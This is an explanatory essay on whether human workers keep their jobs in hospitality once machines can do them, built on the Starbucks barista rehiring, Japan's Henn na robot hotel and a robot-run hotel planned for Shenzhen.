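# Whether human staff survive in hospitality and service work once machines can do the job

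## When a machine can do the job and a person still does it

Hospitality workers in hotels, restaurants, bars and cafés usually deal with customers directly, as do other service workers in shops, taxis and call centres. Machines can now do a good part of this work. Kiosks take orders, software answers the phone, and some taxis drive themselves. Some businesses cut staff soon after bringing in machines. Others kept their staff, or cut them and later hired again, as Starbucks did with its baristas. Economists cite such cases in arguments about the future of work, often without saying whether they mean one company, one trade or the whole labour market.

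### Why hospitality uses so many people

*The Curious Surge of Productivity in U.S. Restaurants* (Goolsbee, Syverson and colleagues, 2025) reports that restaurants and bars employ about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming. It also finds that their inflation-adjusted sales per worker had no trend from 1992 to 2019, while productivity in the rest of the economy grew steadily. Part of the reason is that restaurants and hotels can't produce a served dinner or a night's stay in advance and store it, so staff have to be there when guests arrive and stand idle when they don't. The work also consists of small physical tasks whose order changes by the minute, which suits people better than most machines.

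Keeping human staff is expensive. The National Restaurant Association's *Elevated labor costs had a significant impact on restaurant profitability in 2024* (2025) drew on the accounts of more than 900 American operators. Wages and benefits were a median 36.5% of sales at full-service restaurants, which have table service, and 31.7% at limited-service ones, such as fast-food outlets.

After 2020, restaurant sales per worker jumped to about 15% above the old level and stayed there. FRED's *Labor Productivity for Accommodation and Food Services*, a government series, shows that output per hour at full-service restaurants rose by about a fifth in the 32 years to 2019, then by a quarter in the next five. Robots contributed little to the gain, at least in fast food, where Goolsbee and colleagues had the most detailed data. They traced it to take-out, as visits of ten minutes or less rose from about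 half of all visits to over 60%. Take-out customers do the clearing and washing up at home, so work can leave a restaurant's payroll without a machine taking it over. A fall in staff per meal is therefore poor evidence of automation.

The trade divides its work into front of house, which guests see (greeting, serving), and back of house, which they don't (cooking, laundry, stock). Guests are unlikely to miss a laundry worker they never meet, so any wish for human contact should protect front-of-house jobs first. The division can shift, since an open kitchen lets guests watch the cook, and at an expensive restaurant the food itself shows the patience of the person who made it.

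### What a machine can do and what firms buy

A task is technically feasible for a machine if the machine can do it to a working standard, even if no firm finds the machine worth buying. The gap between feasibility and adoption can be wide. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) measured it for computer vision, software that interprets images. They listed 420 tasks in 263 occupations that the software might take on, asked 3,778 people who know the work how accurate it has to be, and estimated what that accuracy would cost. For a single firm, automation was worthwhile for only about 11% of the pay attached to those tasks.

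Their explanation is that good accuracy is fairly cheap, but going from good to nearly perfect can cost many times more. The cheapest arrangement is therefore often to have a machine do most of the task and a person do the rest. The 11% figure is a model estimate for one kind of AI, and it assumes that each firm pays for its own system. When one supplier sells the same system to every firm with the same task, the share worth automating rises sharply.

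Surveys of actual use also show a gap. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of American firms used AI in early May 2026, with about 14% in retail and 39.7% in the information sector. Large firms adopt AI first, so it reaches a larger share of workers than of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI over the previous winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Neither survey counts jobs, and a hotel that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements is also an AI user.

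### The firm's sum

Whether a firm buys the machine comes down, in the simplest case, to a comparison for each hour of work. The firm should keep the worker when

extra margin the person brings ≥ wage − cost of the machine

Margin here means gross margin, what remains of the price after ingredients and other costs that rise with each sale. "Extra" means beyond what the firm would earn if the machine replaced the worker. The machine's cost has to include repairs and the time of whoever looks after it.

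Suppose a café can pay a worker 20 dollars an hour or use a machine that does the same job for 5. It serves 40 customers an hour, each spends 8 dollars, and the gross margin is 70%, or 5.60 dollars a customer. To cover the difference, the person must bring in 15 dollars an hour more in gross margin than the machine would. The café could raise the price by 37.5 cents per customer, or about 4.7%, if nobody left because of it. The whole increase would count as margin because the ingredients cost the same. At the old price, the person would have to attract 15 ÷ 5.60, or about 2.7, more customers an hour. Charging 20 cents more and attracting a little over one extra customer an hour would also cover the difference.

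The 4.7% matters more than it may seem because a typical restaurant's profit before tax is roughly 5% of sales, according to the National Restaurant Association's *Elevated costs continue to pressure restaurant profitability*. At that rate, this café would make 16 dollars on its 320 dollars of hourly sales, so a mistake about one worker could cost nearly all of the hour's profit.

People are safest where each hour of their work brings in a lot of sales. If the machine were free, the person would have to bring in an extra 20 dollars an hour, or 50 cents a customer, which is not much harder than before. Having few customers matters far more. With 10 customers an hour, the original 15 dollars comes to 1.50 each, nearly 19% of the price. A waiter who serves four diners an hour at 100 dollars a head needs only 3.75 dollars from each, under 4% of the bill.

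That last case bears on a point in *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay by the economist Adam Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. Ozimek observes that the more expensive a restaurant is, the less likely it is to have diners order by tablet or phone, and suggests that people want more human service as they grow richer. That may be true, but expensive restaurants would have more reason to keep waiters even if rich diners were willing to pay only the same percentage of the bill for them as anyone else, because the same percentage of a larger bill is more money.

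### Reasons to keep a person

The reason that interests economists most is the human premium, the extra price or extra business a firm gets because a person provides the service. In Understanding AI's *Seven big advantages human workers have over AI*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that other people's time and attention become a luxury because they stay scarce as other things get cheaper. The premium need not be positive, since many travellers would rather not talk to anyone at check-in. *Human or Robot?* (2025), a study of parcel delivery, cites earlier work in which customers thought human staff essential to the prestige of luxury goods, but it also raises the possibility that people trust a robot more with a valuable parcel because it is consistent and traceable.

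The economist Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), calls a good human-intrinsic when human involvement is part of what the good is. At a concert, for example, robots might play every note just as well, but the audience would be getting a different good, so the question of a premium for human musicians hardly arises. By contrast, most people would agree that a machine-made cup of coffee is still coffee, and the only question is whether they would pay more for one made by a barista.

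A firm may also keep people because the machine is worse or more expensive. A voice system that mishears one order in ten costs the firm money in remakes and refunds that a competent worker would avoid, though better software would end that advantage. Low wages also protect many jobs that robots could do. In his paper *We Won't Be Missed*, described by Fortune (2026), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo makes a longer-term cost argument that even very capable AI needs computing power, and its owners may leave much ordinary work alone if they find more valuable uses for that power.

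Lee adds a case that falls between these two. A clerk at the till discourages theft, even where the employer tells clerks not to confront anyone, because most people are ashamed to steal in front of someone. This works only if the clerk is human, but customers don't pay more for it, so it is not a human premium.

Laws and union contracts can take the decision to automate away from the firm. New Jersey has long forbidden drivers to pump their own petrol, and its attendants owe their jobs to that rule. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's *Lifting Up Worker Voice on Technology* describes a programme that UNITE HERE, the main American union in hotels, casinos and catering, began in 2018 to seek a part for workers in designing and introducing new technology. *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026) relays the union's argument that technology can transform jobs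 as well as replace them. Both accounts come from labour's side, and neither establishes how many jobs the contracts saved.

The most mundane explanation is that the owner hasn't made the change yet. Suppose the café's worker brings in 12 dollars an hour more than the machine would but costs 15 dollars an hour more. By the rule the worker should go, but replacing them would save only 3 dollars an hour, or 15,000 dollars over 5,000 opening hours a year. If rebuilding the counter and retraining everyone else costs 60,000 dollars, the change takes four years to pay for itself. An owner might sensibly wait for the next refit, and until then an observer could easily assume the worker was there because customers like company.

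### Telling the reasons apart

Executives' explanations for keeping human staff are weak evidence, because saying that guests want people sounds better than saying that the robots broke down. An executive may also sincerely believe that guests want people and be wrong.

The cleanest test of a human premium keeps the product the same and changes only who provides it, or who the buyer thinks provides it. One way is to tell only some buyers who made it. In *Creative destruction* (2026), people who knew that AI had designed a game were no less willing to pay for it than people who didn't. For service work, a better test gives customers a real choice at real prices between a person and a machine, side by side, with the person costing slightly more. The machine has to work reliably, because otherwise customers may choose the person only to avoid a faulty machine.

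Outside the laboratory, each explanation for keeping staff implies a different pattern. If the machine is poor or expensive, staff should go when it improves or gets cheaper. If the law requires them, they should disappear across the border, as petrol attendants do between New Jersey and Pennsylvania. If a chain is slow to change, it should run its existing sites as before and open new ones with hardly any staff. If customers pay a premium for human service, the firm should still staff its newest branches, and earn more there, even though the machine works and the law allows its use.

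Companies usually report such gains as same-store sales, the growth in sales at outlets already open a year earlier, which excludes growth from new branches. But a company that brings back staff tends to change the menu, the prices and the furniture in the same year. Same-store sales are evidence about staffing only if the company adds workers at some outlets before others and the two groups are otherwise similar.

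### Four kinds of survival

If a firm passes the test and its customers will pay for people, its staffing model survives, but its segment, the part of the market that sells similar things at similar prices, may still automate. One coffee chain can prosper with baristas because its rivals dropped theirs and the customers who minded switched. A segment can also survive while the occupation shrinks. Ozimek notes that artisans still sell handmade furniture at craft fairs, while factories make nearly all the rest. And an occupation can survive even if employment as a whole does not. Ozimek counts 1.9 million waiters in the United States, slightly below the peak, more than a decade after tablets that take orders and payment reached restaurant tables. If all of them kept their jobs for good, that would secure little more than 1% of American jobs.

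About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, yet the country did not run out of work. Economists call the long-run movement of spending and workers between sectors structural change. Much of it depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1%. Food has a low income elasticity because people can eat only so much. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects a high income elasticity for the "relational sector", where a person's involvement is part of what the buyer values, and so expects spending and jobs to move there.

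Even full employment would not determine how much of the economy's income workers receive. The labour share is the fraction of national income paid to workers, and it can fall while jobs and wages both rise if machine owners' income rises faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the American figure, as a share of output, at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Trammell thinks wages may well rise once machines can do everything people can, but he still expects the labour share to fall towards zero. He adds that a few star entertainers could keep it above zero by themselves, which would do little for a waiter's pay.

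## Starbucks cuts baristas, then hires them back

Starbucks, the world's largest coffee-shop chain, cut its baristas' hours, bought equipment to make up for them, and then paid for more baristas. In April 2025 its chief executive, Brian Niccol, told investors that replacing baristas' hours with equipment had been a mistake. Sales at its American shops were falling then but have since grown for a year, and economists such as Alex Imas have taken the case as a sign that customers want to be served by people. The reversal did happen, but it is much harder to show that the added baristas caused the recovery in sales. The equipment could also never do a barista's whole job.

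### Faster counters, fewer hours

In September 2022 Starbucks showed investors the Siren System, a redesigned cold drinks counter that put ice, milk and flavourings within a barista's reach. By the company's timing, it cut the time needed to make a mocha Frappuccino, a blended iced drink, from nearly 90 seconds to a little over 30. Starbucks planned to spend about $450 million on its North American shops the following year, much of it on new equipment. In mid-2024 it added the Siren Craft System, which was mostly a set of routines for deciding who does what when orders pile up.

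A Siren counter still needs a barista, so managers were betting that fewer people with better tools could do the same work. A shop that makes 60 iced drinks in an hour and saves half a minute on each saves half an hour of labour in total. But that time is saved in half-minute pieces, spread over several people and only on some drinks, and a shop with three baristas can't cut half a person from the shift. The equipment also doesn't help a customer who has a question at the till.

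Stock Analysis' *Starbucks Corporation (TSX:SBUX)*, a page of company data, still shows a fall in staff worldwide, from 402,000 in October 2022 to 361,000 two years later, although Starbucks had opened thousands of shops in between. Starbucks' annual reports put US staff at about 248,000 in 2022 and 211,000 in 2024. Half of the worldwide fall came in the first year, when same-store sales were still growing, so managers were not only responding to a loss of customers. Hours probably fell less than staff numbers, because Starbucks was also trying to give each barista longer shifts.

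From July to September 2024, Starbucks's North American shops handled 10% fewer orders than a year earlier. Niccol arrived from Chipotle as chief executive that September and added staff in a handful of shops. In April 2025 he told investors that the company had been cutting labour in its shops in the hope that equipment would make up for it, and that this had proved wrong. He said he would extend the extra staffing to about 3,000 shops that year, and he scaled back the Siren rollout. The large amount he then spent on the new policy is better evidence that he meant this than the statement itself, because a new chief executive loses little by calling his predecessors' policy a mistake.

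Many baristas had complained of thin staffing for years. Their union, Starbucks Workers United, won its first shop in Buffalo, New York, in 2021. In November 2025, still without a first contract, it began a strike over pay and staffing. The following month Starbucks agreed to pay about 39 million dollars to settle New York City's claims that it had denied workers stable schedules and cut their hours unlawfully. But the union was too small to have forced the national change, and the staff came back because management decided to pay for them. According to Starbucks' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for the year to September 2025, unions represented staff in only about 6% of its company-run American shops.

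### Green Apron Service

In August 2025 Starbucks extended the approach to all its own American shops as Green Apron Service. The annual report describes it as a set of standards and routines meant to give staff more time to make drinks and talk to customers, with technology to improve the flow of orders. *The Starbucks turnaround is happening one customer connection at a time* (Warnick and Dahlstrom, 2026), an article on the company's website, reports 500 million dollars of spending on additional staff and describes a new system that schedules more baristas at peak times.

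Spread over roughly 10,000 shops, 500 million dollars is about 50,000 dollars a shop. If an hour of a barista's time costs 25 dollars with benefits, that pays for five or six extra hours a day, enough for one more person through the morning rush. Starbucks (2026) told investors that the money was for hours at company-operated shops, so it did not reach the 6,800 or so American outlets that other companies run under licence, often in airports and supermarkets.

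In July 2025 Starbucks also announced that it would phase out its pickup-only shops, where customers order on their phones and have the least contact with staff, because Niccol found them too transactional. There were fewer than a hundred of these shops, and they had baristas too, but the decision fits his account of what customers wanted.

### Sales and margins, quarter by quarter

Starbucks' financial year ends in late September, so its fourth quarter runs from July to September. Same-store sales are the number of transactions (orders) multiplied by the average ticket (the average amount spent per order). The figures below come from Starbucks' results for the 2025 quarter, *Company Delivers Global Comparable Store Sales Growth for the First Time*, and from Fast Casual's *Starbucks closes fiscal 2026 with 7.9% North America comp gain* (2026). Changes are from a year earlier.

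| North America, July to September | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-store sales | −6% | 0% | +7.9% |
| Transactions | −10% | −1% | +2.7% |
| Average ticket | +4% | +1% | +5% |
| Shops at end of quarter, including licensed | 18,424 | 18,311 | 18,176 |
| Operating margin | 18.7% | 4.5% | 12.3% |

Same-store sales grew in every quarter of the year between the last two columns. In October to December 2025, they rose 4% both worldwide and in the United States, and worldwide transactions rose 3%, according to Starbucks' *Q1 Comparable Store Sales Accelerate to 4% Globally and in the U.S*. North American growth was roughly 6% in the next quarter, judging by the full-year figure, and more than 8% from April to June, when visits rose 4.5%, according to Warnick and Dahlstrom. Xinhua's *Starbucks Q4 revenue falls 4.5 pct, net income surges 408.8 pct* (2026) reports that worldwide same-store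 sales rose 7.2% in July to September 2026, with the average ticket up 5.2% and transactions up 1.8%. American sales rose 7.7%.

Combining the three columns gives a less flattering result. Orders fell by 10%, then by 1%, then rose by 2.7%, leaving the typical North American shop with about 8% fewer orders than in the summer of 2023. The average ticket is about 10% higher, so sales per shop are up only about 1% over three years, before adjusting for inflation. These figures are rough because the shops being compared change a little each year, but Starbucks has not yet won back the visits it lost.

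Starbucks's company-wide operating margin fell to 2.9% in the 2025 quarter from 14.4% a year earlier, partly because closing shops and laying off office staff cost 755 million dollars in that quarter alone. Without the restructuring and other one-off items, the margin was 9.4%, still five percentage points lower than a year earlier. Starbucks's reasons for the fall included inflation and its turnaround spending, which it said went largely into labour hours. For the whole year, the cost of running its shops rose 11.6% while their sales rose 3.3%.

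The margin was 9.0% in October to December 2025, or 10.1% without one-off costs. In the following quarter it was 8.7%, up 1.8 points from a year earlier. Starbucks attributed part of that rise to putting its Chinese shops up for sale, since a company stops charging depreciation on assets it is about to sell, and said that spending on labour had held the margin back. By July to September 2026 the margin had reached 10.8%, although restructuring costs lowered it. Xinhua reported earnings of 59 cents a share, or 80 cents adjusted. The difference comes to about 240 million dollars after tax, or roughly 320 million before tax at a rate of about a quarter. If all of that was operating cost, the margin without it was about 14%.

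That would be almost back to the 14.4% of 2024, but the two figures are not quite comparable. In spring 2026 Starbucks moved its Chinese shops into a joint venture, which now runs them under licence, and licensed shops bring in less revenue at a higher operating margin. This change does not affect the North American margin, which was still more than six points below its 2024 level, although restructuring costs account for some of the gap. Net profit for the full year was 2.5 billion dollars, a third less than in fiscal 2024.

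### Did the baristas do it?

Some of the timing supports Niccol's account. Starbucks reported that its American sales returned to growth in September 2025, a few weeks after Green Apron Service went national. Autumn drinks alone can't explain the change, because they were on sale the year before too. But the decline had already been easing for months. Orders in North America were down 4% over the 2025 financial year, compared with 10% in the summer of 2024, and the national programme ran for only the last six weeks of that financial year. The programme's first 3,000 shops may have helped, and so may the fact that each quarter was being compared with a worse one.

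Starbucks was also changing much else that customers would notice, and any of these changes could raise sales without more baristas. Niccol set out to cut the menu by about 30%, dropped the extra charge for non-dairy milk, held prices for a year and restored seating that earlier managers had removed. The company also added new drinks. According to Durbin's Associated Press report, *Starbucks says US sales remain a bright spot* (2026), the company said matcha, a powdered green tea, had become a billion-dollar business that brings in customers in the afternoon.

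Closing shops also helped same-store sales. Starbucks closed 627 shops under its restructuring plan in September 2025, including 584 in North America, about 5% of those it ran there. It announced 250 more North American closures a year later. A closed shop drops out of the same-store figures, but some of its customers move to another Starbucks, where their spending counts as growth. If the 584 shops sold two-thirds as much as an average one, and between a third and a half of those sales moved to other branches, sales at the remaining shops would rise by 1.2 to 1.8% with no improvement in service. North American same-store sales grew 6.6% in the year that followed, so the effect would be modest but not trivial.

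The 500 million dollars went to American shops, so other countries offer a crude comparison. Outside North America, same-store sales rose only 0.9% in the latest quarter and transactions fell 2.8%, which suggests that the American spending on baristas helped. Canada suggests the opposite. Same-store sales grew 7.7% in the United States and 7.9% in North America as a whole. Canada has only about one in eleven of the shops that Starbucks runs in the region, so its sales must have grown by something like 10% to raise the average that much. Unless Starbucks spent as heavily on staff there during 2026, its Canadian shops did better without the American programme. Price matters too. In China, in the summer of 2025, the average ticket fell 7% and transactions rose 9%.

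The first 3,000 shops got extra staff before the rest, so the two groups could be compared. Starbucks told investors that the pilot shops had improved on sales, orders and speed. But managers choose which shops go first and tend to give them more attention, so the extra staff may not account for all of the improvement. Green Apron Service also introduced new routines and software along with the staff, so even a perfect comparison would measure only their combined effect.

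The package included Smart Queue, an algorithm that decides the order in which baristas make café, drive-thru and phone orders. Previously, they had made them roughly first come, first served. Warnick and Dahlstrom credit Smart Queue with helping shops hand over café and drive-thru orders in under four minutes. If long waits had been driving customers away, better sequencing and more staff would each bring some of them back.

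Extra baristas can raise sales by making drinks faster and by being pleasant company. Only the second is a human premium, because a machine that made good lattes at the same speed would also bring back the customers who had left over the queue. Same-store sales figures don't separate those customers from the ones who missed the conversation.

Warnick and Dahlstrom's article is full of conversations between staff and customers. Staff in Palm Springs throw a hundredth birthday party for a regular, and a barista in Tennessee comforts a man grieving for his brother. These stories are presumably true, but Starbucks chose them for its own website and would have had plenty to choose from. The article also describes a shop near Atlanta that often handles 1,200 to 1,400 transactions a day, or about one every 45 seconds over a 16-hour day. Its staff know their regulars, but most customers can't be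 getting much more than a greeting.

Many customers have little or no contact with baristas, which also limits how much that contact can explain. Cansler (2026), in *4 operations moves behind Starbucks' 2027 growth plan*, reports Niccol's estimate that roughly half of customers use the drive-thru, where contact lasts as long as it takes to order and pay. Delivery customers never meet a barista, yet finance chief Cathy Smith said that American delivery revenue had more than tripled in five years, that most of it was additional business, and that it had helped to raise the average ticket. Fast Casual reports that the company also attributed the higher ticket to the mix of products, more customers adding food, and pricing. Customers who accept a price rise might be paying a human premium, but they might equally accept it because rivals had raised their prices too.

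The spending could still have paid off. In fiscal 2025 Starbucks kept about 69 cents of each dollar of revenue after product and distribution costs, so it would need about $725 million in extra sales to recover $500 million. That is 2.6% of North American revenue, or closer to 3% without the licensed shops. North American same-store sales grew 6.6% in fiscal 2026. By the keep-or-replace rule, the extra baristas were worth their wages if they caused a little under half of that growth. This seems plausible, but the public figures aren't enough to settle it.

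### What stayed automated

Starbucks kept its machines when it hired baristas again. Customers still order and pay by phone, staff still use Smart Queue to see what to make next, and the company is about to test a new espresso machine, the Mastrena 3. Cansler reports that Starbucks will also start testing AI in the drive-thru during fiscal 2027. The software will run in the background while the barista talks to the customer, and will help enter the order correctly. Niccol gave no dates. AI-powered search in the company's app may eventually let customers order by conversation or through a software agent.

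New systems for staffing, scheduling and the tills are due over the same year. The scheduling software matters because it decides how many baristas a shop has at any given hour. Managers used the time they hoped to save with Siren to justify fewer staff hours. They could do the same with the AI that enters orders if it works well. Niccol says he wants it to bring faster service as well as more attention to customers. For now, software sequences and enters the orders, while a person makes the drinks and talks to customers.

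### More staff per shop, and in total?

Starbucks increased its staff modestly in fiscal 2025. It had about 381,000 employees in September 2025, 20,000 more than a year earlier. Its American workforce grew by about 12,000, to 223,000, recovering roughly a third of the jobs it had lost since 2022. About 214,000 of the American employees worked in its shops, or 21 to a shop. Staff per shop went up, because the company also ran 111 fewer shops in the United States than a year earlier.

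Some of the growth abroad created no jobs, because Starbucks bought a British licensee that year and took over 113 of its shops, whose staff changed employer. It also added 415 shops in China, which needed baristas regardless of staffing policy.

The worldwide total for fiscal 2026 is a poor guide because of the same problem, in reverse and on a far larger scale. The Chinese joint venture took some 8,000 shops off the company's books, and the share of Starbucks outlets that the company runs itself fell from 52% to 32%. That must have cut its payroll by tens of thousands without any café losing a barista. KIRO 7's *Starbucks gives workers stock grants, bonuses amid company turnaround effort* (2026) reports that nearly 200,000 employees worldwide received company shares in November, compared with more than 230,000 in fiscal 2025. These figures count only staff who qualify for shares, so they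 don't show the size of the workforce or what happened to it in America.

The change in American shop employment depends on whether the extra hours outweighed the closures. Spending 500 million dollars buys 20 million hours at 25 dollars an hour, enough for 16,000 people to work 24 hours a week for a year. The number of new jobs was probably smaller, because existing baristas wanted some of those hours. Warnick and Dahlstrom report that 95% of staff now get the hours and schedules they want, and that hourly staff leave at less than half the industry's average rate. The 250 closures of September 2026 would remove about 5,000 jobs at 21 a shop, or fewer if staff moved to other branches. New openings offset about half of those closures over the year. American shop employment therefore probably rose, but it would have needed 25,000 more people to return to its 2022 level.

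Office workers did not share in the gain. Starbucks cut about 900 jobs outside its shops when it announced the 2025 closures. A further round of layoffs the following August included technology staff and people who design and build the coffeehouses (Bishop, 2026, *Starbucks lays off 224 workers tied to Seattle HQ, including tech roles*). Meanwhile, the company enrolled more than 3,000 coaches to help run its American shops and filled every post from within, so baristas could move up. For fiscal 2027 it expects a net gain of only 90 to 100 shops in North America, about half of them licensed, so any new jobs would come mainly from adding staff in existing shops.

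## Hotels run by robots and hotels that sell personal attention

The Japanese travel company H.I.S. tried to run a hotel with almost no staff, but within four years it had withdrawn half of its robots. Pudu Robotics, a Chinese maker of service robots, now plans a hotel in Shenzhen where robots would do every job. Luxury hotels, by contrast, sell the attention of a large staff, often for many hundreds of dollars a night. The H.I.S. hotel is the best-known of these cases, but it is weak evidence about whether guests will pay for human service, because most of the robots failed at simple tasks that any guest would want done.

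### The first Henn na Hotel

H.I.S. opened the first Henn na ("strange") Hotel in July 2015 at Huis Ten Bosch, a Dutch-themed amusement park near Nagasaki. Snyder (2015) reported in *There are robot receptionists at this Japanese hotel* that the hotel used robots for nearly all the work to save labour costs. Robot dinosaurs and humanoids received guests, and a motorised trolley took luggage to the rooms.

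The robot receptionists were partly for show. According to Blooloop's *HIS*, a trade-news item about the company, they told guests to check in on a touch panel, so the panel did most of a clerk's work. Other robots entertained guests. Makery's *I spent a night at the robot hotel in Nagasaki* (2016) describes a small humanoid called Palro that led exercises at 6:30 every morning and posed for photographs. In the cloakroom, a factory-style robot arm stored suitcases in drawers behind glass and waved goodbye to their owners.

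Crowe reported in The Robot Report, a trade publication, that about ten people still worked behind the scenes, watching the security cameras and helping when the technology went wrong. Hideo Sawada, the founder of H.I.S., admitted that robots still couldn't make beds. The hotel opened with 72 rooms, so ten people would have been about one for every seven rooms, which is very few even for a budget hotel. The ratio was less remarkable if the ten did not include the people who made the beds.

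### Why H.I.S. withdrew half the robots

The hotel withdrew 123 robots in January 2019, according to The National (2019). The law firm Reed Smith says the hotel had 243 robots before the cut and removed more than half, which is consistent with The National's figure.

The hotel first removed the Churis, doll-shaped bedroom assistants that couldn't answer simple questions. One guest's Churi kept waking him because it mistook his snoring for a request. The robot dinosaurs at reception couldn't photocopy passports, which Japanese hotels have to do for foreign visitors. The luggage robots could reach fewer than half the rooms and seemed to work only in perfect weather. Staff also had to repair the machines that were supposed to save them work.

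In these cases the robots did the job badly, and a human receptionist who couldn't copy a passport would soon be replaced too. According to Best Practice AI's *Henn-na Hotel withdraws robot staff as they annoy guests*, Tatsuya Fukuda, who oversaw the chain's development at H.I.S., similarly said the hotel was bringing back human staff to maintain its standards of service.

The figure of 123 robots removed also makes the reversal look bigger than it was. The hotel had more than a hundred rooms with a Churi doll in each, so the dolls probably made up most of the robots that H.I.S. removed. Removing them created hardly any jobs, because hotels have never employed someone in every bedroom to answer questions about the weather. The jobs that could return to people were at reception and in luggage handling, and those would have been a handful of posts.

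Guests at other hotels seem to have reacted much as those in Nagasaki did. Zhibin Lin of Durham University Business School and colleagues collected 9,707 customer reviews of 412 hotels in eight countries. According to a press release on ResponseSource, most guests who wrote about service robots felt positively about them, and negative feelings arose mainly when a robot malfunctioned. This suggests that guests want, above all, a robot that works. But the reviews probably overstate how welcome robots would be everywhere, because travellers who dislike robots may avoid hotels that use them.

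### Tablets at the desk and cod roe on the walls

H.I.S. once expected to have 100 robot hotels by 2021 and to sell 1,000 unmanned reception systems to other operators, according to Blooloop. The chain now has about twenty hotels. The pandemic accounts for some of the shortfall, since Japan kept most foreign tourists out for more than two years.

H.I.S. did not give up on running hotels without staff, however. Its reasons had always included a shortage of workers as well as their cost. Yasuhiko Hoshi, of its hotel subsidiary, told the marketing agency VML that Japan's falling population would leave fewer and fewer people able to work in hotels. This changes the calculation of whether to keep workers or replace them, which assumes that the firm can hire at the going wage. If nobody applies for the night shift, the hotel has to choose between a machine and an empty desk, and a poor machine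 may be good enough.

Briefly's *Want a Different Kind of Work Trip?* quotes a spokeswoman, Mami Matsumoto, as saying that the chain has more recently decided hotel by hotel whether to use robots, depending on location and market conditions. The chain is considering more robots where they would cut labour costs, as the technology becomes more dependable. That is easier to explain if the chain cut back on robots because they worked poorly than if it did so because guests wanted human company.

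At some branches the receptionist's job never came back. *Travel Tech Tokyo*, a Tokyo Updates page from the city's government, describes an unmanned reception at the Asakusa Tawaramachi branch, one of the chain's most popular with foreign visitors, where holograms of dinosaurs, ninjas and samurai greet the guests. *Want a Different Kind of Work Trip?* describes another branch, where two humanoid robots in white uniforms nod from behind the desk while guests check themselves in on a tablet. The talking dinosaur got the attention in 2015, but the touch screen next to it was the part that could replace a clerk, and it has outlasted many of the robots.

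HIS USA, the American arm of H.I.S., still advertises the chain on a page titled *Henn na Hotel is the “first ever robot-staffed hotel”*, but the page mostly describes the branches by how many minutes they are from a station or a tourist sight, as any budget chain would. The chain's newer speciality is rooms decorated with other companies' brands. AI News (2026) reports that the Fukuoka branch opened a room themed on spicy cod roe, a local delicacy, in April 2026. It was the chain's 56th such room and extended its Guinness world record for them.

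The business seems to be doing well. According to Envalith, which summarises company reports, the themed rooms have raised average room rates, and H.I.S. opened another Henn na hotel in Osaka in February 2026. Envalith also reports that the hotel division's operating profit grew by 129.6% in the first half of the 2026 financial year. Japanese companies often state a new figure as a percentage of the old one, in which case profit rose by about 30%. The profit is weak evidence about the robots, because the division includes hotels in Taiwan, Turkey and elsewhere, and Japan has had a tourist boom. But the chain has clearly survived its robots' failure. H.I.S. still sells novelty, now through themed rooms, such as one based on cod roe, that need much less maintenance than luggage robots.

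### A hotel planned for Shenzhen

On 31 May 2026, Pudu and Shenzhen Culture & Tourism Industry Development, a state tourism company, signed an agreement to develop a 44-room hotel with a restaurant and gym. The site is an artificial island on the Shenzhen-Zhongshan Link, a bridge and tunnel across the Pearl River estuary. Newsgd's *World's 1st fully robot-serviced hotel to open in Bao'an* lists the jobs planned for robots: reception, luggage, room service, food delivery, housekeeping, security patrols and keeping guests company.

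*China Plans First Fully Robot-Operated Hotel Powered by AI and Robotics* (Mira and Naomi, 2026) reports which jobs each of Pudu's machines should do. Pudu Robotics (2026) described in its announcement what the machines did at the signing ceremony.

| Machine | Planned job in the hotel | At the ceremony |
|---|---|---|
| FlashBot | Room deliveries, automated retail | Fetched and delivered drinks that guests ordered by phone |
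| T300 | Moving luggage and supplies | Carried luggage and used a lift by itself |
| CC1 Pro and MT1 | Cleaning | Detected waste and cleaned floors |
| BellaBot Pro | Food and drink service | Served coffee, with voice and light effects |
| KettyBot Pro | Food and drink service | Carried snacks and showed event information on a screen |
| D5 | No specific job | Performed for the audience |

Most of these machines carry things or clean floors. Pudu has been selling such robots for years and has shipped more than 130,000 units in total. None of the machines in the table does the harder work in a hotel, which is making beds, scrubbing bathrooms, cooking and doing repairs, and the ceremony did not include a robot making a bed, eleven years after Sawada's remark. Pudu also makes humanoid robots, which might eventually take on some of these tasks.

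Pudu's more original promise is that the robots in Shenzhen will share a single AI system that coordinates luggage, deliveries and cleaning across the building. In most hotels, each robot does one job and operates separately from the others. The reception robots are also meant to interpret gestures. If this works, it could remove some of the supervisors' work as well as the porters'.

The hotel was not open to guests when the companies announced it. The island itself opened to the public on 29 December 2025, with a limit of 900 bookings a day, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Shenzhen-Zhongshan Link's west artificial island officially opens for cultural and tourism operations* (2025). Pudu planned a hotel trial with selected rooms and services by the end of 2026. Zhou (2026), in *World's first robo-staffed hotel on the way*, gives early 2027 as the date for the first guest, and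 the companies' plans run to 2030. *Shenzhen eröffnet weltweit erstes vollständig von Robotern betriebenes Hotel* (2026), a German-language report from Chinese state media, describes the hotel as already opening in its headline but puts the opening in the future in its first sentence.

The same report quotes Guo Cong, Pudu's co-founder and technology chief, as promising service with no gaps and no human intervention. Pudu's press release uses the more careful phrase "continuous, autonomous service". Guests might never meet staff, yet a team in a back room could still be watching the cameras and rescuing stuck robots, as in Nagasaki.

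Such a team is likely even if the robots rarely fail. Suppose 31 of the 44 rooms are occupied and each occupied room needs ten robot tasks a day, such as carrying a suitcase or bringing a towel. If the robots succeed 99% of the time, about three tasks still fail every day. At 90%, 31 tasks fail, or one for every occupied room. Somebody has to deal with each failure, and a hotel that small can't spread the cost of a repair team over many guests. As with computer vision, the last few percentage points of reliability will probably cost the most.

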